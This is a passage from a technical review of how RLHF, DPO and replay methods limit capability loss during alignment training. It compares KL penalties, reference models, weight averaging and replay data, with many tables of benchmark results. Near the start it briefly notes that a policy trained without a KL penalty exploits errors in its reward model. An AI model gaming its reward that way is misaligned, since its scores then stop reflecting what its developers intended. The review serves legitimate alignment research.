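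The anchor also slows training, which took twice as long with eight pretraining examples per RL episode. With four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the anchor did not fully preserve performance even on that kind of text. In preliminary tests, 32 examples gave better human ratings but made training several times longer. The anchor's protection also weakened when Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long as usual. The model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT's and ended slightly below.

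The KL penalty remained necessary when training included pretraining text. Human ratings were best at a KL coefficient β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Without the penalty, the policy could exploit errors in the reward model on customers' prompts, where pretraining text offers little protection.

### Reports of an adequate KL penalty

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, viewed the KL penalty more favourably. They trained Alibaba's Qwen chat models using PPO with a β of 0.04 and an added pretraining loss. They found that "with this specific reward model" the KL penalty was strong enough to offset the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code or mathematics. The pretraining loss needed far more data than PPO to be effective. Too large a coefficient on this loss interfered with learning from the reward model, while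 too small a coefficient had little effect.

Differences in the starting model might explain the disagreement with Ouyang and colleagues about reading comprehension. Bai and colleagues included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, so answering chat prompts and test questions may have shared more parameters in Qwen than in GPT-3. A penalty on chat prompts could then protect both abilities. Their reward model may also have pushed the policy less far from its starting point. The larger β doesn't show that the penalty was stronger, because the two teams scaled their rewards differently.

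They may also have measured the loss from different starting points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score after safety training, which includes any loss from supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also compare against the pretrained model. Lin and colleagues compare against the instruction-tuned model just before RLHF, which excludes any loss from fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues don't state their baseline or give scores with and without the penalty, so their finding is weaker evidence than the InstructGPT sweep. The exception for code and mathematics is plausible because one wrong token can spoil a program or a calculation, while a comprehension answer can stay correct despite small changes in wording.

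### Averaging weights

Lin and colleagues found a remedy that requires no choice of contexts. They took the parameters θ₀ from before RLHF and θ from after it, and combined them:

averaged parameters = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* trained OpenLLaMA-3B on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most experiments used rejection sampling, which generates 32 responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores improved at first and then fell. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training only small added matrices.

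A separate experiment with PPO compared averaging with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved much more ability at the same reward.

The quadratic approximation may explain why averaging can work so well. If averaging halves every parameter change, it halves the first-order gain in reward but cuts the drift in every context to a quarter. In the earlier two-parameter example, training without an anchor moved the parameters by (−1, −1). An α of 0.6 reduces this to (−0.6, −0.6), the same change as training with an even mixture of contexts as the anchor. Averaging gives the benefit of a broad anchor without the need to collect one. However, it cannot favour a particular ability, and the quadratic approximation may fail for such large parameter changes in a real model.

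Lin and colleagues propose instead that the models before and after RLHF use partly different features and that the averaged model can draw on both. They expected this to help most in the early layers, where different tasks need similar features. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved. The quadratic argument does not predict a higher reward, so this result favours their explanation, at least for those layers.

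They then divided the model into three parts and chose a separate α for each. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. They recommend an average α of 0.2, which by their formula would keep only a fifth of the change from RLHF. This is hard to reconcile with their report that alignment did not suffer, so they may have defined α the other way round in some experiments.

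The comparison with the KL penalty covers only three coefficients, because PPO collapsed in the experiments at coefficients below 0.05, with models suddenly refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. The PPO model used for averaging presumably also had a KL penalty, so averaging may work best as an addition to the penalty. Averaging is also easier to tune, since a developer can try many values of α after a single training run, while each new β requires another run.

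Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining text into the rejection-sampling data. This did better than averaging on reading comprehension, the ability that Ouyang and colleagues had used to tune their mix, but worse on common sense and translation. The largest mix had 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so it may have contained little text relevant to some abilities. It was also probably a weaker anchor than PPO-ptx's, because it had at most four times as much pretraining data as preference data and gave the pretraining data no extra weight, while Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples per episode and multiplied the pretraining gradients by 27.8.

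### Recent measurements and current practice

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens without a KL penalty. It runs RLHF on a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B using RLOO, which compares each response's reward with that of other responses to the same prompt. It also tests a new method, CFPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Its benchmarks include Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge model prefers the answers, and IFEval, the instruction-following test that Shi and colleagues also used.

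| Training | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.5 | 59.6 |
| RLOO with KL penalty | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| RLOO without KL penalty | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| CFPO with KL penalty | 20.1 | 55.6 |
| CFPO without KL penalty | 22.5 | 54.2 |

With RLOO, the KL penalty at its default strength prevented only 2.9 points of a 15.5-point loss on IFEval. Switching to CFPO with no KL penalty prevented 10.1 points of that loss. CFPO also reduced the loss on six general tests from 12–16% to 4–5%.

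CFPO works on the same contexts as the KL penalty. For each token in a sampled response, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than the alternatives. RLOO's usual implementation clips the objective, so that a token no longer affects training once ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the rewarded direction. CFPO instead maximises

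ρA − |A|(ρ − 1)² / (2ε)

This expression is highest when ρ is ε above 1 for a good response and ε below 1 for a bad one, and it pulls ρ back if ρ moves further. The improvement shows that the way training limits change on the chosen contexts matters, as well as the choice of contexts. RLOO's loss on IFEval may partly reflect longer answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, another judge-based test, fell from 18.2% to 7.3% after a correction for length, while CFPO's fell only from 17.1% to 11.3%. The table gives single scores without error bars, so the small effect of the KL penalty is less certain than the larger effect of CFPO.

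Reinforcement learning aimed at safety can cause smaller losses. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL penalty, rewarding safety on 1,000 harmful prompts and helpfulness on 1,000 harmless ones. MMLU stayed almost the same, at 54.9% against 55.0%, while grade-school mathematics fell from 50.5% to 48.4% and IFEval from 39.6% to 34.4%. The programming score rose from 28.7% to 32.3%. These scores come from one penalty strength, so they do not show how much the penalty contributed. As with RLOO, instruction following suffered most, even though the KL penalty applied to instructions.

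Many recipes for reasoning training now omit the KL penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it from GRPO changed Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 53.4% to 54.0%. The model was training on mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about how removing the penalty affects other abilities.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes a KL penalty as typical for preference training. Çağatan and colleagues likewise use one by default in RLHF but omit it from most of their reasoning experiments. Neither they nor Sabbaghi and colleagues include pretraining text in their objectives.

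Some safety work keeps the second term of PPO-ptx but computes it on different data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) combines a per-token KL penalty with a "PTX loss" computed on supervised fine-tuning examples instead of pretraining passages. This loss should help preserve the model's answers to instructions like those in the examples. It is less likely to restore abilities that supervised fine-tuning has already weakened. PPO-ptx could partly restore them because it used pretraining data as its anchor.

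## Which model serves as the reference, and whether it should move

The reference in a KL penalty is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. It can also be an earlier model (Ouyang and colleagues used pretrained GPT), a stronger model, or a copy of the policy that developers update during training. The choice determines how far a given reward can raise the probability of each response.

### What the best policy inherits from its reference

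Lin and colleagues' formula for the best policy comes from rearranging the RLHF objective. For one prompt, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

Σ π(y) {r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]} = β Σ π(y) ln {π_ref(y) exp[r(y)/β] / π(y)}

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp[r(y)/β] over all responses, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp[r(y)/β] / Z. The right-hand side is then

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalized, an operation known as exponential tilting.

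Suppose a prompt has a safe answer with a reward of 1 and an unsafe answer with a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the safe answer by exp(2), or 7.39, whichever model is the reference. If the reference gives the safe answer 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 45% of the time. If the reference gives it 1% of the time, the best policy gives it only 7% of the time. The table adds the result for a forward KL penalty of the same weight.

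| Safe answer under the reference | Best policy with reverse KL | Best policy with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 81% |
| 10% | 45% | 59% |
| 1% | 7% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% |

Forward KL mainly penalizes removing the common unsafe answer and does little to stop a rare answer from becoming common. These figures assume that training finds the best policy. In practice it may not, because a policy that almost never produces the safe answer rarely receives the reward for it.

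Anchoring with reverse KL preserves the reference model's proportions among responses with equal rewards. For example, if two equally rewarded safe answers have probabilities of 8% and 2% under the reference, and training raises the first to 36%, it raises the second to 9%. Equally rewarded unsafe answers keep their proportions too, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

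A lower β can raise a rare answer's probability further. Raising the 1% answer to 90% requires a β of about 0.15. But a lower β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. An undeserved bonus of 0.3 multiplies a response's odds by 1.8 when β is 0.5, and by 7.4 when β is 0.15.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes narrowing the penalty instead of weakening it. The paper splits forward KL into three parts that measure changes in the total probability of correct answers, the proportions among correct answers, and the proportions among incorrect ones. Its method, CoKL, penalizes only changes in the proportions among correct answers. The best policy is then always correct, and the two answers in the example would end at 80% and 20%. The paper also proves that if the reference is imperfect, a forward or reverse KL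 penalty on the whole distribution makes the best policy sometimes wrong.

Before training with CoKL, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the reference model, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and drops prompts with no accepted answer. The anchor therefore covers only behaviour that appeared in those samples and that the verifier could recognise. The paper reports that CoKL balances learning new tasks and retaining old ones better than existing penalties do. Safety training would need a judge of safe answers in place of the verifier, and the judge's errors would affect what the anchor protects.

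### The reference inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model and does not need to sample from the policy, but it keeps the reference. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

The usual model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. DPO replaces π* with the model in training. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimises

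loss = −ln σ(z), where z = β {ln [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ln [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]}

and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model's odds of the preferred response rise above the reference's odds, even if the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

The gradient's size is proportional to σ(−z), which is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the model and the reference are the same. In the example where the reference gives the preferred answer 1%, σ(−z) has fallen to 0.09 by the time the two answers are equally likely, so the gradient has lost most of its initial strength although the model still gives the wrong answer half the time. With a reference of 10%, σ(−z) is 0.25 at that point.

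DPO also anchors fewer responses than the KL penalty in RLHF, because its loss involves only the stored pairs. Both responses in a pair can become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues note in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) that this usually happens in practice. The lost probability goes to other text, which the loss neither rewards nor penalizes directly.

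### Constraint strength and stronger references

In an early study of these effects, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, on about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. Each model's own starting point served as its reference. The scores below are length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained Mistral model assigned the better response a higher probability.

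| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Pairs Mistral ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output | 70.4% |

At a β of 0.1, a common choice at the time, z was positive for 71.8% of pairs, but Mistral ranked only 49.5% correctly. One would expect this difference if the reference often gave the worse response a higher probability. Weakening the constraint corrected more rankings but eventually damaged the output. A small set of tokens changed probability by extreme amounts, and the token that ends a response lost the most, so answers became longer. A constraint on whole responses did not prevent these changes to single tokens.

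Liu and colleagues then used two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose own scores were 20.6 and 34.4. The table gives the best score across values of β.

| Model trained | Own starting point as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

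The strongest reference was not the best one for Mistral, and Tulu ended below its starting score of 8.5 with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, an earlier model in the same family as Llama 3. The reference and the trained model can divide text into tokens differently, as Llama 3 and Tulu 2 do. The evidence that resemblance matters is stronger for Mistral than for Tulu, which gained only 0.7 points from the Llama reference.

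A mismatch might matter because the reference in DPO's formula sets the target for each pair, and some of a different reference's targets may reflect habits of wording that the trained model doesn't share. With the compatible references, the best β was 1.0, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked best with the model's own starting point. Mistral then finished almost level with its reference, which suggests that it was largely learning to imitate it. A developer who wants to improve a model may welcome this, but such a reference pulls the model away from its initial behaviour. These experiments measured only the quality of answers to instructions, so they don't show which abilities the model lost.

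### References that have lost rare behaviours

A weak reference is a particular problem when the desired behaviour is rare. Developers often distil a small model by training it on a larger model's outputs, then align it using the distilled model as the reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues for aligning the larger model first. Distillation tends to keep common behaviours and drop rare ones, so the small model gives little probability to some of what the larger model could produce. During alignment, it rarely samples those behaviours, and a reverse KL penalty discourages them when they do appear.

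The first test of this used points in a plane, with a true distribution of eight clusters. The larger model had six components, the distilled one had three or four, and the reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. With three components, the distilled model produced fewer than half as many points in the region of maximum reward as the larger model did. Over 20 runs with PPO, GRPO and DPO, aligning before distillation gave higher rewards and less variation between runs, and more training did not close the gap.

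Cha and Cho then trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 language model on samples from a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and distilled it into a 135-million-parameter one. The reward was the probability that a third model gave to the text. Again, aligning the 360-million-parameter model before distillation gave a higher final reward, with both PPO and DPO.

This second experiment is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. The model that supplied the reward was trained on text sampled at a low temperature, which favours the most common outputs, so the target was probably not rare. The references also differed in size, not just recall. The case for aligning first therefore rests mainly on the formula and the experiment with clusters. Neither experiment involved safety behaviour, but the same problem could arise if a distilled model had almost stopped giving careful answers to some kind of request.

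### Letting the reference move

If the reference holds back a useful change, a developer can update it during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues do this in TR-DPO. A soft update mixes the trained parameters θ into the reference after every step, and a hard update copies them every τ steps:

soft update: θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref

hard update: θ_ref ← θ

A hard update sets z back to zero, so the gradient for each pair returns to its starting strength. In the RLHF example, each update also allows another round of tilting. Suppose the reference initially gives a safe answer 1% probability, β is 0.5, and training reaches the best policy before each update.

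| Rounds completed | Safe answer | KL from that round's reference | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.42, but the total divergence reaches 4.32, over four times the sum of the four rounds' divergences. A fixed reference with β = 0.125 would give the same final policy. A moving anchor can therefore limit the drift in each round without limiting the total. If an ability deteriorates in the first round, the next reference has the same deficit, and the penalty then makes the ability harder to recover.

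A soft update has a similar effect. When the parameters move steadily, the reference trails them by (1 − α)/α steps, which is nine steps for an α of 0.1 and a quarter of a step for an α of 0.8. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses such a moving average in reinforcement learning. It approximates the gradient of the KL penalty as F(θ − θ_ref), where F is the curvature matrix of the policy's output distribution. The pull toward the reference therefore depends on how far the model has moved recently, and it fades if the parameters start to change more slowly, however far the model is from its starting point.

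Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of the Llama-3-8B base model for one pass over UltraFeedback, a collection of response pairs. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with a fixed reference, 27.3% with soft updates at an α of 0.8, and 27.7% with hard updates every 32 steps. The advantage on Arena-Hard was smaller, with 21.3% for soft updates and 20.2% for hard updates, against 15.9% for the fixed reference. The AlpacaEval gain may be somewhat inflated, because they took the fixed-reference scores from another paper and chose the settings that did best in their own AlpacaEval comparison. Soft updates with an α of 0.1 or 0.2 scored slightly below the fixed reference.

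An α of 0.8 keeps the reference so close to the model that it can hardly restrain total drift. The low learning rate and short run of roughly 480 steps probably provided most of the restraint. An α of 0.9 made training unstable.

### Whether a moving reference costs abilities

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested other abilities with the MixEval benchmark. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are more informative about side effects because this model was already well trained as an assistant and so had more ability to lose. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

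| Test | Before DPO | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval average | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | 74.6 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.9 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| MATH | 61.0 | 65.2 | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| BBH | 81.0 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 91.0 |

Moving the reference did not reduce the average, and the losses on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K were about as large with a fixed reference. The MATH score fell considerably, but in IPO, a close relative of DPO, soft updates raised it from 48.4 to 62.9. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the test is noisy. The results therefore give no clear sign that moving the reference reduces ability more than keeping it fixed in a short run, and they don't cover long runs.

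The moving reference also did not make the models safer against deliberate attacks. One automated attack succeeded on every prompt against every method, and another attack's best single template succeeded on at least 94% of questions.

Evidence is mixed on whether moving further from the starting model makes a model worse. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on further tasks, the safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, although larger models lost less. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that distance alone doesn't determine quality. Pythia-2.8B got better GPT-4 ratings for qualities such as correctness and harmlessness when trained with moving references than with fixed ones, at the same large KL divergence from the supervised model. The ratings covered 150 provocative prompts similar to the training data, so they are weak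 evidence about unrelated abilities.

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) compared fixed and moving anchors directly, but in small networks that chose among four options. The moving anchor, updated every five passes through the data, did better with three kinds of noisy preference labels, for example scoring 0.780 against 0.702 with heavy random noise. The fixed anchor did slightly better when the test data differed from the training data, scoring 0.706 against 0.698. The score measures the probability of the best option relative to the anchor, so the two strategies are not on quite the same scale. Wang proves that the loss converges steadily with a fixed anchor for suitable step sizes, but with a moving anchor steady descent is guaranteed only between anchor updates. The experiments did not test for lost abilities.

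### Correcting responses instead of penalizing distance

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu et al., 2026) keeps the initial model fixed but uses it to refine the policy's responses. Given the prompt and a response, the initial model either copies the response or makes a minimal correction. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, an added next-token loss trains the policy to produce it. The constraint therefore acts mainly when the initial model can improve the response, so a policy that writes good but unfamiliar responses can move far from its starting point.

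When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on general prompts and on programming with a standard KL penalty, both the reward and the distance from the initial model levelled off. With corrections, both kept rising. In a separate programming experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% for DAPO, a strong reinforcement learning baseline. Training took 48% longer than with DAPO.

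The programming benchmarks resemble the training task, so the higher scores don't show that the model kept its other abilities. Like the KL penalty, the corrections cover only the training prompts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses a more suitable measure of side effects, the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training target.

### Training without a reference

Removing the reference can destabilise training. Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO began to collapse even with a default KL penalty, then tuned the penalty to restore stability. At that learning rate, PPO with no constraint improved at first and then collapsed, with a sudden fall in reward and a jump in KL divergence. A reference can therefore stabilise an aggressive run, but the comparison leaves open whether an ordinary run needs one.

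DPO without a reference also performed worse in experiments by Liu and colleagues. They replaced the ratio π/π_ref with the model's own probability, which is equivalent to rewarding high entropy instead of closeness to a reference. With this change, Mistral-7B's best AlpacaEval score was 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its average answer length was 745, compared with 359. ORPO, which replaces the reference with next-token loss on the preferred responses, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. This suggests that ordinary training on good responses can partly substitute for a reference.

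Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty usually still limits each update. PPO and GRPO clip changes relative to the policy that generated the latest responses, which makes that policy a moving anchor even without a separate reference model. In the runs by Çağatan and colleagues, a better limit on each update preserved more instruction following than the KL penalty did, although limiting each update doesn't bound the total drift.

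## Replay data: stored, borrowed or generated by the model

A KL penalty on the training prompts keeps a model close to its reference only on those prompts and the responses to them. Replay adds other text to the training data, so it can protect behaviour that the new task doesn't involve. This text can be stored (kept from the model's earlier training), borrowed from a similar public collection, or generated by the model itself. PPO-ptx used stored pretraining text in RLHF, but most research on replay concerns ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments below all train models on subjects such as mathematics, hardware design or law, not on safety, although two of the studies measured safety behaviour afterwards.

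### The procedure and its settings

Before training, the developer freezes a copy of the initial model and either collects replay text or generates it with the frozen copy. Each training step draws both new-task and replay examples. The training loss is the next-token loss on the new-task examples plus λ times a replay loss, which is either next-token loss or the forward KL between the frozen copy's predictions and the trained model's.

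Marek and colleagues usually compute the two losses on separate batches, with the replay batch a quarter the size of the other. Here λ sets the strength of the anchor, while the size of the replay batch affects how much compute training takes and how noisy the estimate of the replay loss is. Other researchers shuffle replay into the training data and compute a single average loss, so the share of replay acts as the weight. If a fraction s of the tokens comes from replay, this is equivalent to a λ of s/(1 − s). A 20% share therefore corresponds to a λ of 0.25, and a 50% share to a λ of 1.

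Measuring replay as a share of examples can be misleading when examples differ in length. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model, to the Welsh language, British culture and terminal tasks. Replay made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the records of terminal sessions were very long.

### Self-generated text in place of pretraining data

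A language model is trained to imitate its pretraining data, so text sampled from it should resemble that data. Marek and colleagues tested whether such samples are good enough for replay. In a small demonstration, they trained a two-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, the model lost the ability to do each earlier task as it learned the next. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks for replay, the model could still do all of them.

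They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They made several passes over the mathematics and stopped when the loss on held-out text began to rise. The replay weight λ was high, at 10. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model mathematics but made it worse at predicting general text. Replay with KL caused the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. Replay with next-token loss was only slightly worse. LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, taught the model less than ordinary fine-tuning and caused more forgetting.

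Chat models are harder to sample from because they learn to answer users' messages, and nobody can write messages that cover everything a model learned in pretraining. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only a start-of-text marker, and it wrote the kind of text found in pretraining data. One sample began like a report of a medical trial, another introduced the story of Cinderella, and a third was Python code.

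In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they compared replay text the model generated itself with text borrowed from the training data of OLMo 3, a fully open model. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. With a KL loss, both kinds of replay text almost completely prevented forgetting. With next-token loss, replaying the borrowed text led to more forgetting than using no replay.

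### Why borrowed text can make forgetting worse

Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token loss made Llama learn OLMo's text as a second new task. The earlier example of the frozen program shows how this can happen. The initial model gives "close" a probability of 0.5, "quit" 0.4 and "kill" 0.1. Suppose that the borrowed text comes from programmers, who write "close" 20% of the time, "quit" 20% and "kill" 60%. The gradient of next-token loss with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the frequencies in the text:

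(0.5, 0.4, 0.1) − (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) = (0.3, 0.2, −0.5)

Training moves against the gradient, so from the first step it makes "kill" more likely and the other words less likely. If the model matched the borrowed text exactly, its forward KL from the initial model would be 0.56, nearly four times the drift of 0.149 that safety training caused in the original example. A KL penalty on the same text has zero gradient at the start, because it takes only the contexts from the borrowed text and gets its targets from the frozen copy.

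Stored pretraining text causes much less of this conflict because the model has already learned to predict it. That would explain why next-token loss did nearly as well as KL in the mathematics experiment. With self-generated text, the two losses differ only in noise, and Marek and colleagues think small batches made that difference matter.

A developer without the original data therefore has two reasonable options: generating replay text or using borrowed text with KL. Running the frozen copy on replay text adds some computation. However, the evidence against using next-token loss on borrowed text comes from one experiment on a small chat model, and other researchers have had good results with that method.

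### Borrowed text combined with a KL penalty

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) replayed borrowed text with next-token loss and found that this greatly reduced forgetting. They fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks such as simplifying text or writing headlines. Each task had only 1,000 training examples, and LoRA limited the trainable parameters to less than 0.5% of the model's size.

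The replay text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Some runs also had a reverse KL penalty towards the initial model, which applied to the new task's examples but not to the web pages. Forgetting is the fall in the average score on six benchmarks, including IFEval, HumanEval and MMLU. The gain on the new task measures how much closer in meaning the model's answers came to the correct ones. The table gives averages over the four models.

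| Web passages per new example | KL weight | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Replay alone cut forgetting by about two-thirds. Replaying three passages per example with a weak KL penalty cut it from 15.4 points to 2.0 without reducing the gain on the new task. A KL weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting even without replay, but the model also learned less, as usually happens when the penalty applies to the contexts that training is meant to change.

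Two differences could explain why borrowed text helped here but harmed Llama in the Verilog experiment. Training on borrowed text with next-token loss resists the changes that the new task causes, but it also introduces changes of its own. Riemer and colleagues' fine-tuning did great damage without replay, so there was more for replay to prevent. OpenWebText may also be closer to Qwen's pretraining data than OLMo's text is to Llama's. The results still suggest that borrowed text did some harm, because forgetting stayed near 5 points however much of it they used (5.4 with one passage per example, 4.6 with three and 4.9 with seven). A KL penalty on the same web pages would show how much of the remaining forgetting came from the next-token targets, but they did not test one.

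Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay and found the samples too similar to one another to make much difference, but they don't describe how they generated the samples. Marek and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which preserves the model's own probabilities, whereas lower temperatures favour common outputs. The success of self-generated replay may therefore depend on the sampling method.

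### Effects on the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help a model learn a new task, even though it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on a fixed set of four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. A replay fraction ρ of the fine-tuning steps used additional web text. They shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps constant, so replay did not displace any new-task data.

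They measured the benefit as data efficiency: how many times as much new-task data a model without replay would need to reach the same loss. With the best replay fraction, data efficiency was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. It rose to 2.06 for instructions when they put both stages under a single learning-rate schedule.

Larger models also benefited from replay. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on human demonstrations to operate websites, reached 32.9% accuracy without replay. Adding borrowed general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation task did. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning Basque from 200 million tokens gained up to 2% on a Basque common-sense reasoning test when its training included general web text.

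Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons why replay improves performance on the new task. Fine-tuning is unstable for its first few steps, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model is also more likely to overfit a small dataset, and mixing in broader data can reduce this. The benefit disappeared when the model had already seen three quarters of the new-task data in pretraining, and a high replay fraction then sometimes hurt performance. Refusal datasets are often small, so replay might make refusal training more effective too, but these experiments included no safety task. They also measured only the new task, so they don't show how much old ability replay preserved.

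Replay is more likely to slow learning when it replaces new examples. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions, then repeated the run with 59 of them replaced by replay examples. The replay questions came from stored data, and the frozen model wrote the answers. The largest drop in score on any of four other tasks shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49. When the replay answers also came from stored data, the largest drop was 0.88 points and the medical gain was 0.98. These figures are averages of only two runs, and part of the protection may come from training on less medical data.

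Very small shares can also be useful. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), a model learned one subject and was then fine-tuned on another. Mixing 1% general web text into the first subject's training helped a 135-million-parameter model retain that subject through the later fine-tuning. At one billion parameters, where the experiments also tried a share of 10%, replay still preserved general performance but helped less with retaining the first subject. The best share therefore depends on the model and on whether the aim is to protect old abilities or to make new ones last.

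### The limit set by capacity

Replay cannot preserve everything if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million parameters. Once pretraining has nearly filled this capacity, the model has to overwrite some of what it has stored to learn anything new.

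They tested this by pretraining two models of that size on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuning both on Spanish with KL replay on self-generated text. The model with less pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model with more pretraining could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, and λ determined the balance between them.

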